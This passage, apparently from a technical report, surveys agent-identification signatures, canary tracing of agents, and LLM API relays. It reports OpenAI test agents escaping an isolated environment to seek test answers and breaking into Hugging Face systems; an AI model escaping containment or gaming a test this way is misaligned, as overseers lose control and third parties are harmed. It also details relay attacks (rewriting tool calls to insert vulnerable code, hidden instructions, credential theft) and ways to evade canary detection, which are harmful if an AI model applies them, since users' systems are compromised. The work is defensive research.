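Signature-Input is sent as one line, and the dots stand for an 88-character signature. The part in round brackets lists what the signature covers, here the host name (`@authority` in the standard) and the Signature-Agent header, which gives the address where the agent's operator publishes its keys. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and make this signature valid from 12:00 to 12:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The `keyid` is a hash of the public key, and the `tag` marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.

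The agent doesn't sign the request as it stands. It builds a short text from the listed parts, which serves as the canonical form, and signs that:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": (the value of Signature-Input after "sig=")
```

The shop's server checks the request as follows:

1. It fetches the list of keys from a fixed location on agent.example, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, unless it already has a recent copy.
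2. It picks the key that matches the `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the short text from the request that arrived and verifies the signature against it.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

As with DKIM, the two sides don't need any earlier contact. The operator's identifier is the address of its key list, not the key, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation.

The server must look up each key by both its `keyid` and the address that published it. If it searched all its stored keys by `keyid` alone, an attacker could publish a key at evil.example, let the server store it, and then sign a request that names agent.example. The server would find the attacker's key, verify the signature, and attribute the request to agent.example. The operator of agent.example couldn't prevent this by changing its keys, because the server would never fetch them.

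A valid signature doesn't show that the operator is honest, because anyone can set up a domain, publish a key and later move to another domain. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest operators that want websites to recognise them. The method also identifies agents less specifically than Chan and colleagues had in mind, because every instance of an agent can share one address.

### What proxies and CDNs can change

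The table shows what happens when the shop's own server checks a request that an intermediary has changed. The middle column is for the minimal signature above, and the last column is for one that also covers the method (GET, for example) and the full address, including the search terms.

| Change on the way | Minimal signature | Signature that also covers method and full address |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy adds a header of its own | Verifies | Verifies |
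| A translator changes the agent's IP address | Verifies | Verifies |
| A company proxy decrypts the request and encrypts it again | Verifies | Verifies |
| A CDN reorders the search terms | Verifies | Fails |
| A CDN changes the path from /laptops to /store/laptops | Verifies | Fails |
| A CDN replaces shop.example with an internal host name | Fails | Fails |
| An intermediary removes only Signature-Agent | Fails | Fails |
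| An intermediary removes all three signature headers | Looks unsigned | Looks unsigned |

The signature doesn't cover the IP address, so address translators don't break it as they break IPsec's Authentication Header. It is part of the request rather than the connection, so it also survives TLS inspection if the company proxy passes on headers it doesn't recognise.

The label `sig` appears in the Signature, Signature-Input and Signature-Agent headers. The general standard allows an intermediary to rename it in the first two, where it isn't part of the signed text. In Signature-Agent the label is part of the signed text, so a proxy that renames it there also invalidates the signature.

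A CDN that needs to change the host name or path can verify the signature before changing the request, then forward it to the shop with the result, for example in a header that identifies agent.example as the sender. Meunier and Major allow this but stress that the result doesn't replace the original signature, and they ask proxies not to strip the signature headers. The shop can't check the result after the CDN has rewritten the request, and it must make sure that the result really came from the CDN. Otherwise an attacker who reaches the shop's server directly could send the same header.

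This resembles ARC, which failed between organisations because email receivers could not judge so many unfamiliar forwarders. A shop has to trust only one CDN, which it chose and pays, so this is much more practical. But if the CDN makes a mistake, the shop still has no independent evidence.

### Signing less or signing more

The minimal signature survives the most changes, but it doesn't cover the method, path or body, so anyone who copies it can use it for any request to the same site until it expires. Someone who copied the three headers at noon could attach them to an order for ten laptops until 12:05, and the shop would attribute the order to agent.example. A copied signature could stay usable for up to 24 hours, the maximum lifetime Meunier and Major recommend. TLS keeps outsiders from copying the headers, but every intermediary that decrypts the request can copy them. The copied signature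 wouldn't work at other shops, because it covers the host name.

Signing the method and path limits a copied signature to one page. Signing the full address limits it further, to one query, but the signature then fails if a CDN reorders the query parameters for caching. Meunier and Major suggest signing individual parameters instead, so that their order doesn't matter. To protect the body, the agent must also send and sign a hash of it. They don't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body, and because an agent sending a large file would first have to hold all of it in memory.

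A nonce, a random number that the agent uses only once, would let a server reject a second copy of the same signature. Meunier and Major recommended nonces in their August draft, but the September draft adds no requirement beyond the general standard. Nonces are hard to enforce at scale because every server that might receive a copy has to check and update the same record of used numbers in a single step.

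Agents have an incentive to reuse signatures, because modern versions of HTTP send a repeated header once per connection and then refer back to it. An agent that reuses one signature therefore sends less data than one that signs each request. Meunier and Major advise against reuse because a reused signature is in effect a password that intermediaries can read.

A minimal signature with a short lifetime is probably enough for reading public pages. For a purchase, the signature should cover the method, path and body, and the first server that acts for the shop should check it before anything rewrites the request.

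### When the check fails or the signature is missing

Meunier and Major want servers to distinguish an invalid signature from one they could not check, for instance because agent.example was offline when the server tried to fetch its keys. They advise treating an unchecked signature as one signal among several, neither trusting the request nor counting it as a forgery. A server should also keep its stored keys when a fetch fails, because otherwise an outage at agent.example would make every website reject its agents at once. Websites will still reject them if the outage lasts until the stored keys expire.

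Storing keys also delays the response to a theft. The method has no way to announce that a key is stolen. The operator can only remove the key from its list, and a server may keep accepting the key until its stored copy expires. Copies of Meunier and Major's sample list expire after a day.

A request that has lost all its signature headers is harder to deal with. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent of a DMARC policy, and Meunier and Major say that a server can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature. A website could remember that agent.example always signs (pinning), but it would need to know that the unsigned request came from agent.example. The only clue left is the name in the User-Agent header, which anyone can forge.

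A website could still reject unsigned requests that use a known operator's name, but this works only if the operator signs all its requests. In May 2026, Kravcenko reported in *What Web Bot Auth Means If You're Already Blocking AI Crawlers* that Google published keys for its AI browsing agent but did not sign requests from Googlebot, its search crawler. Kravcenko expected most requests in Google's name to remain unsigned for at least another year.

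A server can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature in its reply. If a proxy is stripping the signature headers, the agent's retry will fail too, but its operator will have an error to investigate.

### Who signs and who verifies

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the working group adopted it. Besides OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, signs requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. *Web Bot Auth*, a guide from the bot-detection company Fingerprint, also lists Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents, and the agent maker Manus. Akamai, Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's cloud division now verify signatures for websites. But Lumar describes the method as niche on the open web.

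Apparently no one has published measurements of how often these signatures fail or disappear in transit. OpenAI's advice that websites check whether their proxies preserve the headers suggests that some proxies don't. Honda and colleagues' method for testing TCP options would work here too, with signed requests in place of unknown options.

Changes between drafts are another likely cause of failures. Early drafts put a plain address in Signature-Agent. The current draft requires operators to put a label, such as `sig=`, before the address, and lets servers choose whether to accept the old form. A preview copy of Cloudflare's documentation still pointed developers to a draft from before the change, so requests could fail even when the operator and the website both followed their instructions.

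Some critics object more to who checks the signatures than to the signatures themselves. Crawlbase (2026), which sells web-crawling services and so has a stake in the dispute, points out that when Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its programme for approved bots, on 1 July 2025, it also made blocking the default setting for AI crawlers and started a trial of per-page charges for them. Crawlbase argues that "identity became provable and permission became sellable on the same day", and that the web is splitting into a signed lane and an unsigned one.

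Any website can fetch an operator's keys and verify signatures itself, without a CDN. Cloudflare acknowledged in 2025 that a small site may not know which operators to look for, and proposed registries, which are lists of key addresses that anyone can publish and any site can import. It also released a demonstration for Caddy, a free web server. Cloudflare still has influence even with registries, because an operator must also supply a contact to become a verified bot there, and Cloudflare decides which bots it trusts. Cloudflare's default settings matter a great deal to an agent's operator because it is the largest CDN.

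In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan considers a broader version of this worry, that private companies could build identification systems that favour certain agents or don't work with competing systems. Chan had seen no evidence of this and recommended that governments watch for it without stepping in yet. Crawlbase's dates show that Cloudflare sells access as well as checking identity, but not that it treats agents unfairly.

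### Many customers behind one signature

An agent's operator may not run the browser that the agent uses. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, for example, is a cloud browser that customers' agents control remotely. In its public preview, the service signed every request with a single key, so all its customers looked like one agent to websites. If one customer's agent flooded a shop with requests, the shop could block either all the service's customers or none.

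Cloudflare reported in 2025 that Amazon planned to give each customer its own key once the method had matured. Registries would help with this too, because CDNs would need to obtain many new keys. Separate keys would let a website tell customers apart, but not the people or agent instances behind each one. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could use it to track that person.

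A request can also carry two signatures. In Meunier and Major's example, a user's agent signs a request and passes it to a cloud browser. The browser adds its own signature, which covers the agent's signature and every part of the request that the agent signed. If the browser's signature didn't cover those parts, someone could move the agent's signature to a different request, and the browser's signature would still seem to support it. If the browser has changed a part that the agent signed, it must sign the request independently, without covering the agent's signature.

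The website verifies each signature separately. If both are valid, they show that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves such delegation to other work. Signed payment mandates are one attempt to prove that kind of permission.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Operators sign requests because they want websites to recognise their agents, but attackers don't want to be recognised. An agent that exceeds its instructions may also send requests that its operator never planned to sign. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had to deal with such an agent in July 2026.

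According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out an entire intrusion into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack within hours from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it still didn't know which model the agents used, or whether a company hosted the model or the attackers ran it themselves.

The agents came from an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. They had escaped from an isolated environment and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected, not knowing that its models were responsible.

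OpenAI found the connection on 20 July while investigating a separate alert about its test. The agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on another company's service. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion.

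The two companies found the answer a week after the attack ended, and only by comparing the different parts of the evidence each had kept. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, there would have been no second company investigating.

### Tracing an agent through its vendor

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make such connections deliberately. The affected website can see what the agent did but not whose it is. The vendor that hosts the agent's model logs the text going into the model by account, but can't see what the agent does on other people's systems. The proposal is to give the agent something distinctive to read, called a canary, and then look for it in the vendor's logs:

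1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a canary where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary, and sends the vendor the canary and a narrow time window.
3. The vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The vendor reviews the matches. It can then warn or suspend the account, or hand over its details if the law requires it.

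The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. This works very well against an operator that isn't hiding. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations and in the server responses of a hacking exercise.

The tracking code, or canary, must still reach the model, and the operator's own software can remove it first, much as middleboxes remove unfamiliar options. Agents often clean up or summarise web pages before the model reads them. In the hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues tested a filter that removed anything resembling a tracking code. Canaries in file names still reached the model 90% of the time and those in visible text 87%, but those in the page's hidden metadata tags only 24%.

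An operator trying to avoid detection can have another program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys exact strings. The authority can instead use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. Each property is common, so the authority secretly picks several at random from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

In the conversation tests, for example, the list had 30 properties. The authority drew five, and a session matched if the vendor found at least three. An operator that knew the list but not the draw could remove ten properties from everything its agent read. At least three of those ten appear in 27,252 of the 142,506 possible draws, so the operator would avoid a match about 19% of the time. Removing 20 properties would raise that to 81%, and the operator would have to remove 28 to be certain of avoiding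 a match. The agent also needs these properties to do its job, so removing them makes it perform worse.

Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, on ordinary web pages, and on an agent that tried to break into 15 practice websites. The table gives the results with five properties per session. In targeted rewriting, the operator knew the list of properties and replaced every one it found.

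| Test | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Practice websites | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeats the method in conversations, where each property appears only once or twice. With nine properties, however, the vendor still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations, and the rewriting removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers. In a separate run with six properties on the practice websites, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard everything that contains too many of the listed properties, but with nine properties and a threshold of six, this would have discarded 84% of ordinary conversations.

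The false matches are a bigger obstacle. If 10,000 sessions were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 innocent matches and 10.6% would produce 1,060. The stricter setting, with nine properties and a threshold of six, would reduce the innocent matches in conversations to about 20, but it finds only 79% of the marked conversations. So these properties can give a vendor leads, but they can't by themselves justify suspending an account. A random code has almost no false matches, so it is much better evidence when it survives.

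The accuracy figures may also be too high. In the web and hacking tests, the marked sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text. Chocron and colleagues didn't test sessions of equal length or search a real vendor's logs.

Hugging Face might not have needed to plant a canary. Chocron and colleagues note that any long string the agent has read can serve as one if it is unique within the time window, and a server's replies to an intruder contain many such strings. Hugging Face could have sent some of them, with timestamps, to every major vendor. This would have worked only if the agents' model had read the strings directly, instead of handling them with a script, and if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

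The search also ends at the account the model provider has on record. If an agent reaches its model through a relay, that account may be the relay's, and investigators would have to continue the search in the relay's logs.

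## What relays between agents and models change

Investigators who trace an agent to a relay may get no further, because some relays exist to hide their customers. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 relay servers that help people in China use American models that aren't offered there. Each relay pools model-provider accounts and issues its own keys to customers, so a provider sees only the relay.

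### Why people use relays

Besides access, many customers want a lower price. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists median discounts of 94% to 98% off official prices at the ten cheapest of 49 relays. Other customers want one interface and one bill for models from many companies. Relays of this kind, such as Amazon's Bedrock and OpenRouter, can operate entirely in the open, and a company can run its own with the open-source program LiteLLM.

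As Xie and colleagues describe it, a relay handles a request in five steps:

1. It checks the customer's key.
2. It picks one of its own accounts with a provider.
3. It attaches that account's key to the request and forwards it.
4. It passes the reply back as it arrives.
5. It records how many tokens the request used. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for use.

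The relay can read everything that passes through it. It has to read the model name to know where to send the request, and it has to read the messages to convert them from one provider's format to another's.

Relays also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the first. Running a relay in-house removes the resellers but still carries risks. In August 2026 LiteLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

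### Agreed changes and hidden ones

Relays routinely change what they carry. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes in normal service format conversion, caching (storing results for reuse) and the use of a fallback model that the customer has accepted. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes hidden changes, such as a relay dropping the beginning of a long conversation to save tokens. The same kind of change can be acceptable or not, depending on what the customer agreed to.

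| Change | With the customer's agreement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a message | Converts one provider's format to another's | Alters the command inside a tool call |
| Using another model | Switches to an accepted fallback | Sells a cheaper model under the requested name |
| Storing data | Reuses a stored result | Keeps or uses passwords found in the traffic |
| Adding text | Adds instructions it has disclosed | Adds hidden instructions and charges for them |
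| Shortening a conversation | Applies a published limit | Silently drops earlier messages |

### Relays that inject code

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones collected from public communities. The researchers ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment, let it carry out every tool call that came back, and watched for harmful effects. They also let the relays see planted cloud credentials, which they monitored. They counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a tool call with a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

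One paid relay and eight free ones did so. Seventeen free relays used the planted cloud credentials, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. No paid relay used the credentials, but 28 paid relays are too few to show that paying makes a customer safer. Even if they had been a random sample, one injecting relay in 28 would be compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 18%.

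Two of the injecting relays hid what they were doing. One began injecting only after 50 requests, and the other injected only in Rust or Go projects where the agent was running commands without asking its user. Liu and colleagues could have missed other relays if their tests didn't meet the conditions that trigger them.

A customer can also reach a dangerous relay through one that looks honest. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and strangers soon began routing traffic through them. The decoys received 440 coding sessions containing 99 credentials, and 401 of those sessions were running commands without asking for approval. The people using these sessions had no way to know where their traffic had gone.

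Customers can partly protect themselves. In a test on synthetic data, a rule that allowed software only from approved sources blocked every ordinary injection and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. However, an attacker who had planned for the rule got past it every time.

### Getting a different model

Three teams tested whether relays deliver the model they charge for, by sending the same questions to relays and to the providers' own services.

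*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. The study found 17 of these services in 187 research papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. If a service substituted a different model, a paper may report results for a model that never produced them.

In late 2025, the researchers tested eight models at three of the services using fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. The method wrongly flagged honest services only 3% of the time in a controlled trial, so test errors probably don't explain most of the 11 mismatches.

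Some of the 11 are puzzling, though. In four, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the customer had asked for, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. At two services, answers sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the services weren't using the same model all the time.

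A model with the correct fingerprint can still perform poorly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning time to save money, which would not change its fingerprint. Higher prices didn't predict better answers.

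Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial relays with GateScope, a tool that identifies models by patterns in their answers to 55 questions. It recognised 97% of the GPT-5 answers that came directly from OpenAI. At the nine relays that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97% and was above 90% at four.

GateScope also tested memory by running a 25-turn conversation five times. Through OpenAI, GPT-4o always recalled earlier details. Through one relay, the model recalled them at the end of only two of the five runs, either because the relay had cut the conversation or because a weaker model was answering. Variation in response times was less informative, since a busy server or a slow network can also cause it.

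### Testing the same relays twice

In the most recent study, in October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly but cheaper models often miss. They asked each question five times each through the relay and the provider.

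Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others for behaving differently from the official service. If price made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), above the usual 5% threshold. A second calculation gave p = 0.02, but they added it after the first had missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence. The flagged problems also varied widely. At one cheap relay, Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic, while the smallest flagged difference was 94% against 99%.

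When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of the nine relays again and two new ones, so a single good result doesn't stay reliable for long. One of the two newly flagged relays charged the official price. Its version of Astra sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet and sometimes answered the same question correctly. A customer would see this if the relay were sending some requests to an older model.

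### Disabled tools and unexplained tokens

An application can tell a model not to use any tools for a request. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls anyway. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one relay, and all 30 named a harmless placeholder tool. The official services returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round. The relay may have changed the request, the model may have ignored it, or a format conversion may have gone wrong. Whatever the cause, the application should refuse any tool call that it didn't permit.

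Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one short question, OpenAI counted 36 tokens and three of the relays counted about 4,400. Almost all of the extra tokens were cached, and the surplus had a fixed size, which would happen if the relay added the same instructions to every request. But a relay that inflated its counts could produce the same figures.

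All five of these relays were flagged for their answers in both rounds. Hidden instructions could explain both findings, because they can change a model's answers without anyone replacing the model. The relay with the largest surplus seemed to be adding a coding assistant's instructions to requests.

Only one of the five let the researchers check its bill against its account balance. It had charged for the tokens it reported, at its listed prices, to the cent, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Cached input, where most of the surplus appeared, made up 29% of its charges for Astra. The GateScope billing test also relies on the relays' own token counts. Two relays failed it by charging 7.6% and 62.8% more than those counts and their listed prices implied. One of the eight that passed had reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did, though its answers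 may have been longer.

### Why the injection results don't add up to one rate

Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 replies to harmless requests about code and software setup and found no confirmed cases of injected code. This need not contradict Liu and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 28 paid and 400 free | 20 paid |
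| Main sources | Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | English-language services that accept cards or PayPal |
| Test | An agent at work, carrying out tool calls | Single requests, with no tool calls carried out |
| What counts as injection | A tool call replaced with an attacker's command or package | A harmful addition to a written answer |
| Result | 9 of 428 relays | 0 of 3,332 replies |

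The first result is a share of relays and the second is a share of replies, so adding them would be meaningless. Counting relays in both studies doesn't help much, because if 9 in 428 relays everywhere injected code, a sample of 20 would still contain none about 65% of the time. The samples also come from different markets, and a relay that attacks only coding agents would probably not have tampered with the single requests that Wu and colleagues sent. Their result is good evidence that the 20 relays weren't adding harmful code to ordinary answers, but weak evidence about what those relays would do to an agent with access to a developer's computer.

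### What outside tests miss

A relay can save money by replacing the model for only some requests, which is much harder to detect than replacing it for all of them. Suppose the real model answers 120 of 125 questions correctly and the cheaper one answers 100. A relay that always used the cheaper model would be easy to catch, but one that used it for a quarter of requests would score about 115, and chance alone produces a gap of five or more answers about 29% of the time.

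Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing real answers from different models. The table shows how often their test flagged the mixture.

| Share of requests replaced | Astra replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Astra replaced by GPT-6 Luna | Opus 5 replaced by GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

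GPT-6 Luna is a cheaper relative of Astra with more recent knowledge, so questions about recent events don't distinguish the two. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose their questions using the same cheaper models. A relay that the study didn't flag could therefore still have been replacing a quarter of its Astra answers.

More specialised tests do better. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present a method called IRIS, which asks a model for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases. IRIS counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model, then works out the share of requests that went elsewhere:

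share replaced = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

Here *f* is the proportion of unusual replies from the relay, *a* is the proportion the real model gives, and *q* is the proportion the substitute gives. If the real model gives 2% unusual replies, the substitute gives 42%, and the relay gives 14%, the share replaced is 12/40, or 30%. For pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well, it detected a relay that replaced 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. The number of questions needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share replaced, so catching a relay that replaces 3% would take about ten times as many.

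All of these methods assume the relay isn't trying to cheat the test. Requests for random digits are easy to recognise, and a relay could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheap one. Researchers have also trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

A changed instruction is harder to find than a changed model. Suppose a shop instructs its agent never to reveal customers' addresses, and a relay deletes that instruction. The right model is still answering, and its replies to general questions may look the same. To detect this, the shop would have to send requests that the instruction should block, both through the relay and directly, and compare how often the model refuses.

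Such comparisons can show that something has changed, but not what. In the second round, one relay's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, compared with one refusal through Anthropic. An added instruction, a filter or a different setting could have caused the extra refusals. When Wu and colleagues excluded refusals, the relay's answers were no different from the official ones. In the shadow-API study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to one kind of manipulated request were less harmful through all three services than through Google, with harmfulness scores of about 0.67 against 0.90. Safety tests run only through those services would have underestimated the model's risk.

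Copying leaves no sign in the replies. Liu and colleagues caught 17 relays only because someone used credentials the researchers had planted. A relay that merely kept a customer's source code or private messages would have passed all these tests, and would also pass a check of the provider's signature on the reply.

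## Signed model responses that a relay may reformat

A provider's signature on a reply could expose the changes that outside tests miss, though it can't reveal copying. Such a signature is hard to design because relays may reorder a reply's fields, change the spacing, or regroup the chunks of a streamed reply. Any of these harmless changes breaks a signature over the exact bytes.

The tool call matters most because the agent carries it out, and a relay can make it harmful with a small change. In one test in *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a correct fix for a bug in Django, a web framework. The relay replaced one function name in the fix, `conditional_escape`, with `mark_safe`, so Django no longer neutralised hostile code in text from visitors. The coding agent applied the altered fix, all the tests passed, and the agent reported success.

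Across 60 attempts at Django bugs by five models, altered fixes failed a hidden security check 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% for untouched ones. Filters that look for suspicious content helped little because the new line was valid, plausible code. With 5% false alarms allowed, the best filter caught 30% of the altered answers to programming exercises and 9% of the altered Django fixes.

### One order written two ways

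Suppose the office manager's agent asks a model to order a laptop. The model's tool call arrives as JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields:

`{"name":"order","arguments":{"laptops":1}}`

The relay reads the call into its own software and writes it out again. The fields come out in a different order, with some extra spaces:

`{"arguments": {"laptops": 1}, "name": "order"}`

Both texts order one laptop, but their hashes differ. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme solves this by sorting the fields by name and removing the optional spaces. Either text then becomes:

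`{"arguments":{"laptops":1},"name":"order"}`

Real systems would hash this with SHA-256, but this example uses a toy hash that is easier to follow. It starts at zero and, for each character, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the character's standard code number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Tool call | Hash of the text as it stands | Hash of the canonical form |
|---|---|---|
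| As the provider sent it | 178 | 873 |
| After the relay reformatted it | 699 | 873 |
| After the relay also changed 1 laptop to 9 | 202 | 416 |

A signature over the number 178 would fail as soon as the relay reformatted the call, while a signature over 873 would remain valid after reformatting but fail if the relay changed the order.

The canonical form must keep tool calls in their original order, because copying a file and then deleting it isn't the same as deleting it first. It treats 1 and 1.0 as the same number. It also requires every field name to be unique, since some programs might read `{"laptops":1,"laptops":9}` as one laptop and others as nine.

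### Signing only what the agent will carry out

Luo and colleagues built a scheme called sign-c on this idea. Like DKIM, it signs selected parts of a message. It adds a signing gateway in front of the provider's model and a small verifier on the agent's computer, and needs no changes to the agent or the model:

1. The local verifier signs the agent's request and sends it to the relay.
2. The relay reads the model's name and forwards the request to the provider.
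3. The gateway checks the signature on the request and passes it to the model.
4. When the model answers, the gateway picks out the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the field that gives the reason why the reply ended.
5. The gateway signs those parts together with some details of the conversation.
6. The relay reformats the reply if it needs to and returns it.
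7. The local verifier recomputes what the gateway should have signed, and lets the agent act only if everything matches.

The reason for ending is on the list because a relay could change it to make the agent repeat an action. What the gateway signs in step 5 is

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn within it, *q* is the request and *c* is the list of actions from step 4. κ puts its input into canonical form and H hashes it.

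The session and turn number stop a relay from reusing an old reply. Suppose the model ordered the laptop in turn 3 and the relay saved the signed reply. If the relay returned it again in turn 5, the tool call and signature would both be genuine, and without the turn number the agent would order a second laptop. The local verifier rejects the reply because its turn number is 3, not 5. The hash of the request stops a relay from attaching a genuine answer to a different question. When a check fails, the verifier reports whether the action was changed, the request was changed or the turn was replayed.

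### Making a missing signature count

None of this helps if the relay can delete the signature unnoticed, so the local verifier pins the provider's key and signing policy. It has to get both from a source other than the relay, which could replace the key with its own or report that the provider doesn't sign.

Luo and colleagues describe two ways for the verifier to get the key and the signing policy. If the agent's computer can reach the provider directly, the verifier fetches them over TLS from a fixed address on the provider's website. If all traffic has to pass through the relay, they come packaged with the verifier's own signed software. Browsers similarly ship with a list of websites that they must contact only over TLS.

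Once a route is pinned, the verifier expects a signature, so it can detect a deleted one. A forged signature fails the check, and if the relay sends the request to a provider that isn't pinned, the signature comes from the wrong key. The relay can still refuse to forward the reply, but the user will notice.

Pinning has drawbacks. If a provider replaces its key, every verifier with the old one will reject genuine replies until it is updated. A user who adds a new provider without pinning its key gets no protection on that route. And if the relay's operator also supplies the verifier, the operator can pin any key, so users have to get the software from somewhere else.

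### How sign-c compares and performs

Luo and colleagues compare sign-c with six alternatives on three requirements:

| Design | Detects a changed action | Relay can still route requests | Tolerates harmless reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection, no relay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusting the relay | No | Yes | Yes |
| TLS on each connection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Content filters in the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
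| Encrypting everything from agent to provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signing every byte of the reply | Yes | Yes | No |
| sign-c | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The designers assigned the ratings themselves, and the content filters did catch some changes. There are also options besides signing everything or signing nothing. AEX, for example, signs a canonical form of the whole reply.

To choose what to sign, the researchers tested signatures covering different parts of the reply on 439 pairs of original and altered replies. Signatures that left out the tool call missed the attacks, while those that covered both the tool call and the model's ordinary text rejected honest replies that the relay had reformatted. Only a signature over the tool calls and the reason the reply ended caught every attack without rejecting honest replies.

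They then ran sign-c with new-api, a popular open-source relay program. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, tampering succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence and never with sign-c. The agent completed 80.9% of its users' tasks under attack with sign-c, compared with 87.2% without an attack.

The verifier rejected none of 694 untampered AgentDojo replies, but that result is still compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%, which could matter to an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. The test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. It didn't cover reassembling streamed replies or converting between providers' formats, both of which relays do routinely.

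Sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. For a one-second reply, the overhead would be about 0.3%, which is still negligible. The signing gateway in these tests ran alongside the researchers' own copy of the relay, not at a model provider. Luo and colleagues argue that a provider's signer would do the same work, but the tests don't cover the practical problems of running one at a provider's scale.

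### What sign-c leaves unsigned

Sign-c doesn't cover the model's ordinary text, the token counts or the fields that identify the model, so a relay could change a summary, a medical answer or a bill without breaking the signature. Most of the changes that Wu and colleagues found at relays were to these unsigned parts. Some agents run code that the model writes in its ordinary text, and for them the signature would have to cover more of the response.

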